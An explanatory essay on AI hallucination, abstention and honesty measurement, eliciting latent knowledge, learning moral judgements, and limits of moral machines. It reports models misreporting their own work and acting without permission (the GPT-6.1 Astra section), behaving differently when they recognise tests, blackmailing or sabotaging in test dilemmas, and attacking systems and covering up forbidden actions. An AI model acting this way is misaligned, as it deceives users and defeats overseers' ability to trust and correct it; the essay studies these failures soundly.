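Gemini 4 Carbon is therefore wrong on at most about 4% of all questions, but its net score is no higher than 64, so it answers at most about two-thirds correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, Fable would score 43, and a model with Gemini's hallucination rate could match that by answering only half of the questions correctly. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

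A model can also gain accuracy by answering more often. Suppose one version gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 30. The next version abstains on 17, and of its 13 extra answers, 6 are right and 7 wrong. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66%, but false statements rise from 10 to 17, and the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) falls from 50 to 49. Anthropic reports a similar result in the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

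A low error rate can also be misleading. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, gives results from a multilingual factual test on which Mythos Preview had the lowest error rate of the models compared. It was wrong on 12.1% of questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% correct. So about 27% of the answers it did give were wrong.

Developers now have some reason to care about abstention. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall model ranking, and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions correctly would score 11 of those 15 points by abstaining on the rest. If it guessed on the rest and got a tenth of those guesses right, it would score only 6.4.

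### False reports about a model's own work

A factual test doesn't measure whether a model reports its own actions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview that this was because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said it would also push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

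This happened even though the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. A model that loses track of a long task may give a false report unintentionally, but the report still misleads a nurse who relies on it. Such reports are easy to check, though, because a computer can log every action.

Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to assert things it knew to be false, if its instructions asked for this and it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer passes a factual test if it is right.

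Another weakness of honesty tests is that models often recognise them as tests. Anthropic's analysis of internal activity found that in 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives little indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A good score could therefore overstate how honest the model is when nobody is testing it.

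### Looking things up

The most direct way to supply a missing fact is to look it up. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o answered 90% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with web search, compared with 38% without it. But a search can return a page that is wrong or out of date, and the model can misread a good one. Varun Magesh and colleagues found in 2024 that commercial legal research tools, which retrieved documents before answering, still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The researchers also counted a true statement as a hallucination if its citation didn't support it. Newer tools probably do better, and retrieval gives users a source to check, but it can't guarantee truth alone.

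A model also has to recognise when it needs to search. Yona, Geva and Matias point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) that a model with no awareness of its own uncertainty will search too often or too rarely. Such a model also can't judge whether to trust a document that contradicts its memory.

### What abstaining costs

Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure, by penalising wrong answers during training as well as in tests. The number of correct answers lost this way depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration doesn't ensure any separation. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

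The usual measure of separation is the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and calculated how many of its right answers it would have to withhold to cut this to 5%:

| AUROC | Right answers withheld |
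|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

A model with an AUROC of 0.71 that could answer 750 of 1,000 questions correctly would have to withhold 390 of those correct answers. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. Several of those studies used older models, such as GPT-4, so current models may have to withhold fewer correct answers.

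Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more truthful mainly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know. The results for Fable 5.2 fit this argument, since the model still gives a wrong answer more often than it abstains. The low hallucination rates of the Gemini models aren't clear evidence against it, because they don't show how many right answers the models withheld. Yona and colleagues also cite several studies in which longer reasoning made models hallucinate more. In contrast, Fable 5.2 became more accurate with more computing effort, and its errors didn't increase.

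They propose that a model should express its uncertainty instead of either answering plainly or not answering. "I think it was 1912, but I'm not sure" should mean that the model might well give a different year if someone asked again. This requires honesty rather than truthfulness, so it is achievable even when the model can't tell whether its answer is right. The 390 right answers are kept but hedged, and the nurse still has to check them. Errors that the model makes without any uncertainty also remain, and only better knowledge can remove those.

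### Signs of doubt inside the network

One way to detect doubt is to ask the same question several times. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a measure called *semantic entropy*, which groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is 0. If four out of five agree, it is 0.50. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai have an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. But a model that gives the same wrong date every time also scores 0. Pesaranghader and Li recommend measuring calibration to catch such confident errors. That can show that a model is overconfident in general, but not which of its answers are wrong.

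A second approach uses the network's *activations*, the numbers that its layers compute. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a reply such as "I don't know". The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.811, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

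Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each network's components. Those in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers counteracted them, often too weakly. Strengthening the later components, even by a factor of 1,000, didn't help. A small separate network that read the activations of all these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the model itself. It also improved decisions on tests that were not part of its training.

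These were questions with no definite answer, or questions about a text that lacked the necessary information. A model that has learned a wrong birthday may contain no sign that anything is missing. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which detectors trained to recognise true statements on some subjects worked poorly on others. They also mention an attempt to train models to confess their errors. The models learned to admit deliberate violations of safety rules but not hallucinations, perhaps because nothing inside the network marked the hallucinations as errors.

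### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal* methods, which go back to work by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in the 1990s, use any measure of a model's confidence to guarantee a limit on how often it answers wrongly. For example, a hospital could collect 999 questions that are typical of what its nurses ask, with the correct answers. It runs the model on all of them, ranks the wrong answers from most to least confident, and sets a threshold at the confidence of the 50th. If the model answers only when its confidence is above that threshold, the probability that it answers the next question wrongly is at most 5%.

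To see why, add the next question to the other 999. If all 1,000 come independently from the same source, each of them is equally likely to be the one that came last. The model gives a wrong answer to the last question only if that answer is among the 50 most confident wrong answers of the whole 1,000, and the chance of this is at most 50 in 1,000. In general, with $n$ test questions and a threshold at the $k$th most confident wrong answer,

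$$\Pr[\text{the next answer is given and wrong}] \le \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The proof doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its confidence is calibrated. If the confidence measure is useless, the guarantee still holds, but the model has to abstain much more often. At a 5% limit, the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 would still withhold about half of its right answers.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. If the model answers only 100 questions in 1,000 and gets 50 of them wrong, it meets the limit even though half its answers are false. Other versions of the method limit the share of errors among the answers given. Like a PAC guarantee, the limit is an average, so it may not protect patients whom nurses rarely ask about. The guarantee no longer holds under distribution shift, which could happen without any change to the model, for example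 if nurses start consulting it only about difficult cases.

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed in 2024 how to delete the least certain claims from a longer answer until everything that remains is correct with a chosen probability. In their experiments, the method guaranteed a probability of 80–90% while keeping most of the original text.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Setting such a threshold, penalising errors and training a detector all require someone who knows the right answers. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked how to train a system to report what it knows when no human can check the report, a problem they called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

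In one example, a network guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show after any action it might take. A thief could tamper with the camera so it still shows the diamond after the theft. To predict the footage correctly, the network may have to represent the theft somewhere in its activations, even though a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong. The owners train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer the question "Is the diamond still there?", but they can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand themselves.

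Two different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. One translates what the first network represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. Their answers match whenever people can tell what happened and differ only after a theft that fools people. More training examples of the same kind can't separate the two, so which one training produces depends on the inductive bias of the training method. If the training data includes a clever theft mislabeled "still there", the second reporter fits the data better than the first.

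Christiano and colleagues considered ways of favouring the translator. One is to penalise reporters that need a lot of computation, since imitating a person's reasoning should take more computation than reading off a fact. But if the first network represents the world in terms very unlike human concepts, translation might take more computation than imitation. They applied a worst-case standard, rejecting any proposal for which they could describe a plausible failure. A method that fails this standard may still work on the networks people actually build.

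In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to identify what a network knows without using any human answers. They trained a detector on the network's activations so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1 without both being near 50%. Many features other than truth also meet these conditions. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that when a text also included a fictional character's opinion, the method could produce a detector for that opinion instead.

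Alex Mallen and colleagues had more success in 2023 with detectors trained on correct answers to easy questions. They taught language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and trained the detectors on prompts without the name. On harder questions with "Bob" in the prompt, the best method recovered 75% of the difference in AUROC between the models' truthful and untruthful answers. This suggests that detectors trained on questions people can check may also work on some that people can't.

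The researchers could measure this only because they knew the answers to the harder questions too. When nobody knows the answers, a reporter that imitates human judgement would be as convincing as one that translates correctly. The imitating reporter would also pass a test like MASK, because it would give the same answer with or without pressure.

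## Learning moral concepts from human judgements

Nobody can check whether an action was wrong in the way that someone can open the vault to see whether the diamond is still there. A machine that learns "wrong" or "harmful" from examples therefore has to get its labels from what people say or do.

### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online, which gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021) assembled 1.7 million judgements by crowd workers about everyday situations, such as ignoring a friend's phone call. They then further trained a language model with 11 billion parameters, already specialised in common-sense questions, to predict the judgements.

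Delphi's verdicts changed sensibly with small changes in wording. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It rated throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

Delphi gave the correct judgement on 92.8% of examples kept out of its training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. So moral judgements have patterns that a network can learn, unlike the coin tosses in the no-free-lunch theorem. But the comparison favoured Delphi, because GPT-3 had no training on the collection. The test examples also came from the same source as the training examples, unlike the questions the public asked.

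The public sent Delphi more than four million queries and soon found failures. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked whether to kill one person to save 100 others, and Delphi's answer was yes, but it changed to no when he raised the number to 101. Other users got Delphi to approve of genocide by adding that it would make everybody happy. A feature that compared two statements rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. Jiang and colleagues later replaced the online system with an improved version and worked to reduce its social biases.

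### What people say and what is right

Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected in 2021 that Delphi had learned what crowd workers say, which is different from what is right. A model trained the same way on judgements from a society that accepted slavery would have labelled slavery acceptable if it predicted those judgements perfectly.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgements without establishing which are correct. They place it within the philosopher John Rawls's account of ethics, in which people sometimes revise a principle because it conflicts with their judgements about cases, and sometimes reject a common judgement because it conflicts with a principle of justice. Delphi supplies only the judgements about cases. In the version that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, they describe Delphi as predicting the judgements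 of US participants, acknowledge its limited cultural awareness, and explore combining the model with principles.

This reply gives Delphi a well-defined concept to learn, namely whether people in this crowd would call an action wrong. A PAC guarantee can cover that concept like any other. But a care robot also needs to recognise cases where the crowd is mistaken, and the labels don't mark those cases.

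Later language models did well on similar tests without a collection of judgements like Delphi's. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. In 2025, they found that Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral and trustworthy than that of *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. But Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. Developers have since replaced all these models with better ones, but a higher score for agreeing with people or winning their approval doesn't answer Talat's objection.

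### One set of actions, opposite goals

A machine could learn from people's behaviour instead of their judgements. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan warns that a machine copying human behaviour would also copy human failings, such as theft, and might magnify them. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, a more ambitious method, infers the goals behind people's behaviour so that a machine can pursue those goals better than people do.

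Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal the goals. Suppose a nurse has three options for a patient in pain, and always gives the right dose:

| Option | Value if the goal is the patient's good | Value if the goal is the patient's harm |
|---|---|---|
| No painkiller | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| The right dose | 1 | −1 |
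| Ten times the right dose | −1 | 1 |

Perhaps the nurse wants the patient to do well and always chooses the best option. But she would make the same choice in every situation if she wanted to harm the patient and always chose the worst option for doing so, because the best option for helping the patient is the worst one for harming them.

A randomised trial can show whether sedatives cause falls, but no experiment on the nurse can distinguish between these explanations. Asking her doesn't help, because speaking is also an action. The harmful but incompetent nurse would say that she wants the patient to recover, because she chooses her words, like her other actions, in a way that serves her real goal badly. A robot that accepted the second explanation and tried to help her achieve that goal would give ten times the right dose.

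To state this generally, let $R$ be a person's goal, expressed as a value for each action in each situation. Let $p$ be the person's *planner*, the process that turns the goal into behaviour, $p(R)$. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner $-p$ that treats each goal as $p$ would treat its reverse. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R),$$

so the opposite planner with the opposite goal produces exactly the same behaviour.

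Any other goal also fits the nurse's behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For example, the nurse might want only to collect stamps but have a planner that gives painkillers whatever the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann add that caution can't fully protect a robot with no information about which goal is right. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one worth 1 and the other −1, with no way to tell which is which. Choosing wrongly loses 2 compared with choosing correctly, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average. No method can guarantee an average loss below half the largest possible loss.

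In one respect this result is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem: opposite goals fit everyone's behaviour, including that of the kindest nurse.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

A preference for simple rules lets networks learn from photographs despite the no-free-lunch theorem, but it fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the goal. Adding two minus signs to a program for the well-meaning nurse turns it into a program for the harmful one. The two programs are nearly the same length, so simplicity gives no real reason to prefer either explanation.

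Some bad explanations are probably simpler than the right one. One is that the nurse has no goal and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds, which would mean that if she forgets a dose at the end of a double shift, she wanted to forget it. A program for either explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Since every complete explanation must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, none can be much shorter than these two.

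A realistic explanation of human behaviour also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. In one experiment, having people think about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so an explanation has to specify the size of each error. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the right explanation longer than the bad ones, but they state this as a conjecture because "realistic" has no formal definition.

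The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would need to know the right explanation first.

### Assumptions that do help

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people want or how they make mistakes, and that it can't get these assumptions from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

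The strongest such assumption is that people always choose what is best for their goals. This rules out the harmful nurse, but it treats every mistake as intentional. A common alternative, *noisy rationality*, assumes that people choose better actions more often:

$$\Pr[\text{action } a] \propto e^{\beta V(a)}$$

Here $V(a)$ is the action's value to the person and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose well. With $\beta = 3$, the well-meaning nurse gives the right dose about 97% of the time, no painkiller about 3%, and ten times the right dose about 0.2%. A robot that observes these frequencies and assumes she chooses this way will rank the three options correctly.

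Noisy rationality works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues described a person who sets out for a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation at a doughnut shop on the way. If this happens every day, a learner that expects only random mistakes will infer that he prefers doughnuts. A learner that allows for temptation can also consider that he was heading to the café.

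Programmers can't list every human weakness, so in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a network learn from data how people plan, with some added assumptions. This could work better than assuming the wrong weakness, but the networks' planning errors outweighed the benefit of learning from data.

People often agree about what others want and when others have made a mistake, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. A language model can learn many of these assumptions from novels, advice columns and other texts in which people explain each other's behaviour. Its developers then assume that those explanations are mostly right, which is reasonable for ruling out the harmful nurse.

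Everyday cases are harder. If a patient refuses to use a walking frame, he may have forgotten how often he falls, or he may care more about walking unaided than about safety. The robot has to distinguish these reasons, because whether taking the frame away harms him depends on what makes him better off. Two experienced nurses who know him well might disagree about whether it does.

### Does moral training carry over to new situations?

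Even when everyone agrees on the labels, a model can learn a rule that fits the training examples but fails elsewhere. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026), calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment. He is concerned about distribution shift, since more capable models work in situations increasingly unlike their training.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested which kinds of training carry over. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, several kinds of further training:

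| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

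The advice was least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, a model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%.

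Separate audits of many other kinds of misbehaviour showed a larger difference. Training on similar dilemmas did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Developers who looked only at the original tests could therefore have mistaken a narrow fix for a general one.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

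A possible explanation is that 10,000 examples of a model refusing to blackmail someone fit both "behave well in stories like this" and "don't coerce people", while a stated reason can distinguish the two rules. Kutasov and colleagues also think the reasons matter, though they say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

Other researchers have found broad improvements. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI study that rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness. One open model improved on subjects and tests outside its training, but the results on other models were much weaker. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used,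 in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

It is less certain that such improvements last. Anthropic notes that the agents' methods were not tested after extensive further training on other tasks. In Kutasov and colleagues' study, the benefits did survive further training, but that training also aimed to make the model harmless. The study doesn't show whether the benefits would survive months of rewards for finishing programming tasks.

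Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is a judgement from experience and gives no failure rate, but it covers newer models and real incidents. It is compatible with the May study, in which the most obvious kind of training also generalized poorly. That study shows that better training can generalize further, but it doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

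### When people disagree

Suppose a patient with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died years ago. Some carers would say he is at work, to spare her grieving again, and others would call that lie wrong. If 70% of people call it wrong, no model can correctly predict a randomly chosen person's answer more than 70% of the time. Training on more examples will improve the model's estimate of the 70% but won't raise that limit.

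The majority view also depends on who does the labelling. Suppose 90% of people in one town call the lie wrong, but only 20% in another. If 80% of the labellers come from the first town, 76% of the labels will be "wrong", but if 80% come from the second, only 34% will be. A model trained on the majority label would learn opposite verdicts from the two datasets, even though neither contained a labelling error.

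Agreeing on a principle doesn't settle such cases. Arvan points out that philosophers disagree about what Immanuel Kant meant by treating people "never merely as a means". Some think it requires that people actually consent, others that they could consent, and others that they would rationally agree from an impartial standpoint. If a confused patient refuses a sedative, the first reading forbids giving it, but the third might allow it.

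One person's judgements can vary too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values, and others in which hearing an argument changed people's minds about which choice was rational. A label may therefore depend on how someone asked the question as well as on what the labeller values.

Combining consistent judgements can even produce a contradiction. Suppose three nurses accept the lie about the husband only if the truth would do nothing but distress her and lies to prevent distress are acceptable:

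| | The truth would only distress her | Lies to prevent distress are acceptable | This lie is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Nurse 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each nurse is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion. A model that perfectly learned the majority's answer to each question would give contradictory answers. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method of combining judgements can always avoid such contradictions if it treats all people alike and all questions alike.

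Developers could keep every individual answer and train the model to predict how opinion divides. A nurse could then learn from the model that 76% of people like those in the training data object to the lie, and that most of them come from one town. The nurse would still have to decide what to say when the patient asks where her husband is.

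## What the limits mean for machines that make moral decisions

If a patient asks a robot where her husband is, the robot could hurt her by answering or by staying silent. Some philosophers argue that no machine can make such choices morally, and a few base their argument on the limits of computation.

### The halting problem and moral reasoning

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that a machine that learns its moral principles from data might weigh considerations for an unknown number of steps. No program can determine in advance, for every machine and every question, whether the weighing will end, so a military drone might never decide between its options. Passamonti concludes that these machines can't reason as people do and aren't moral agents.

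The halting problem is undecidable because it covers every program, but a hospital only needs to know whether its own robot will answer. The makers can ensure that it does by ending deliberation after two seconds and having the robot call a nurse if it hasn't decided. Calling a nurse will sometimes be the wrong choice, but the robot will never get stuck deliberating. As Fox argues, a moral machine has to decide quickly anyway.

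Some moral questions depend on undecidable facts. Suppose a woman leaves her money to a hospital if a certain program ever stops, and to her son if it runs forever. No method can determine who should inherit for every program a will might name. Human executors have this problem too, and they would probably ask a court to set a deadline. The difficulty is finding out whether the program stops, not the moral question of whether to respect her wishes.

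Passamonti accepts that machines can compute some moral decisions, and that the argument may not cover rule-based or limited machines. The remaining conclusion is that no machine can settle every moral question that someone could construct. People can't either, unless human minds can do something that no program can, and the halting problem gives no reason to think they can.

In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) makes a related mistake by writing that guarantees of aligned behaviour "can never be total" because of Rice's theorem. The theorem doesn't rule out a complete proof about one program that engineers designed to make such a proof possible.

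### How much can morality ask?

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and builds on this to propose the *moral tractability thesis*, which is that computational limits constrain moral thought and behaviour in people too. A theory for guiding action should therefore set only problems that its followers can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. Philosophers should revise any theory that requires more.

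The principle that "ought implies can" says that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. A nurse does nothing wrong by missing a fall in one room while working in another. By similar reasoning, an agent has no duty to choose the best of a billion treatment plans if no agent can find it in time.

But "can" has two meanings here. Suppose a nurse has forgotten the code to a medicine cabinet, and the code is 4917. She can press those keys, but she can't work out that they are the right ones. Likewise, a robot can carry out any of the billion plans, including the best. Complexity theory shows only that it may be unable to identify the best one. The argument therefore needs a stronger principle, that people have a duty to do only what they can work out they should do. This is plausible as a claim about blame, since nobody would blame the nurse for failing to guess the code. It is less plausible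 as a claim about which action is best for the patient. Even the ordinary principle is controversial, and *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) cites an article by Saka called "Ought does not imply can".

Stenseke's thesis mostly avoids this problem because it concerns moral theories as guides to action rather than as standards for judging outcomes. The thesis is also less demanding than it seems, because a problem that is intractable in general can be easy in the cases an agent meets. If only five of 30 treatments interact, a robot can check the 32 combinations of those five and judge each of the other 25 on its own.

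*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes how an agent might divide its limited resources between breadth and depth. *Breadth* counts the individuals the agent considers and the influences between them, and *depth* is how many steps ahead it looks. Ten patients who can all affect one another have a breadth of 100 (ten patients and 90 influences), while four such patients have a breadth of 16. A nurse can therefore think much further ahead about four patients than about ten. She could also consider the ten as a single group, but then she would have to treat them all alike. Two nurses with the same values may disagree because one considers more patients and the other looks further ahead.

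Kanwal and colleagues see moral theories as strategies that suit different situations. They measure each strategy by its *moral regret*, the expected loss compared with the choices of an ideal agent without limits. But that agent maximises a sum of welfare over time. Someone who thinks it wrong to lie to the patient about her husband, whatever the results, won't accept that honesty is a way to approximate maximising that sum.

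### An objection that doesn't depend on computation

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) gives an argument that would apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power. He imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, the father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so he consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

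Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow, yet nobody would criticise a borrower for using an app to calculate compound interest, or a driver for trusting a good mechanic. Anyone competent could solve those problems for them, and if the advice turned out to be wrong, they could say they had acted sensibly. Adam's decision, however, remains his own whoever advises him, and any remorse he comes to feel will be for what he did.

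Sparrow, following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. A person who has faced a similar choice and lived with the result can stand behind their words, while the same words on a tea towel are banal. A machine has no such life, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could have grounds to believe its remorse was genuine. He accepts that designers can make machines better or worse at achieving given goals, but he thinks the designers and users make the ethical decisions.

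*On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023) changes the story by giving Adam an AI, Hal, that has observed him for years and can predict most of his choices. Adam has to decide soon, can't, and is about to toss a coin. Nobody else knows him as well, so he asks Hal which choice best fits his own values and his father's. Asking Hal seems reasonable, and Adam is still responsible for the decision. Gogoshin also questions whether remorse is the only basis for trusting someone's good will, and points out that most wrongdoing comes from weakness, selfishness or inattention, not difficult dilemmas.

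Hal's case shows that a machine can give useful moral advice, but Gogoshin acknowledges that it doesn't show Hal is a moral agent. Hal's predictions could also mislead Adam, because what Adam would usually do may not be what he should do.

Sparrow may be right that a machine can't take a moral decision seriously in the way a person can. A hospital still has to decide whether to let a robot give sedatives, and for that it needs to know how often the robot will do harm.

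### People have the same limits

If a program could in principle reproduce human thought, undecidability and intractability limit people as much as machines. Even if no program could, people, like machines, still learn from limited examples and measure the world imprecisely. Shaw, Stöckel and colleagues conclude in *Towards Provably Moral AI Agents in Bottom-Up Learning Frameworks* that nobody should hold machines to standards that people don't meet. They consider it enough for a machine to do at least as well as people, once it has had time to learn its society's values.

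That is a sensible answer to a demand for perfection, but equal error rates don't always mean equal risk. If each of 1,000 nurses has a 1% chance of not knowing about a dangerous combination of drugs, about ten of them won't know. If 1,000 wards instead use one robot model with a 1% chance of having this gap, there will probably be no such errors, but there is a 1% chance that every ward is in danger. Machines that are allowed to make mistakes while they learn also need supervision, just as people let children make moral mistakes but keep them away from dangerous drugs.

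People can't foresee most of what their actions cause, either. James Lenman used this as an objection to consequentialism in a 2000 article, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, which seems good, but she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Even a trivial act can have vast effects, because delaying a couple by a few seconds can change which child they conceive and who that child's descendants are. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we almost never know which action is right.

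The usual reply is that people answer for expected results, not actual ones. Let $v$ be the foreseeable benefit of an action and $N$ the total value of its unforeseeable effects. If those effects are as likely to be good as bad, they average zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v + N] = v,$$

and the foreseeable benefit decides the matter. But this doesn't make it likely that the action will turn out well. If $v$ is 1 and $N$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1,000, the chance that the action does more good than harm is only 50.04%.

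Lenman objects that ignorance is no reason to treat the unknown effects as balanced. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that balancing is justified when every story about a distant disaster has an equally plausible opposite, as with the bandit. Balancing is harder to justify when there are specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects. Robots on every ward might free nurses to spend more time with patients, or hospitals might employ fewer nurses until nobody is left to notice the robots' mistakes. These possibilities don't simply cancel out, so even the expected result is uncertain.

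Expected results are a workable standard, though, for judging the decision to give one dose of a sedative. A robot that gives a dose with good reason to think it safe has not made a bad decision merely because the patient has an unknown allergy. The standard also covers what the robot should have checked, such as whether the patient had been drinking.

### What each design gives up

Following rules saves time because somebody has already done the thinking. A robot with the rule "never wake a sleeping patient" doesn't have to work out the effects of waking each one. It will usually be right, but it will leave a diabetic patient asleep when his blood sugar is dangerously low. Stenseke calls the trust that such rules will keep working "optimistic conservatism". A rule can also survive because nobody gains by breaking it alone. Every nurse might prefer the shift to change at eight instead of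 seven, but a nurse who alone arrives at eight just leaves a colleague waiting.

Another way to save time is to stop at the first plan that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. If one plan in 100 is good enough, a robot that tries 459 plans at random has a 99% chance of finding one, even if there are billions of plans. This doesn't help if good plans are extremely rare. The robot also has no guarantee of how close its plan is to the best one. Dougherty asks what "good enough" means when an approximate plan affects people, since the shortfall may always affect the same patients.

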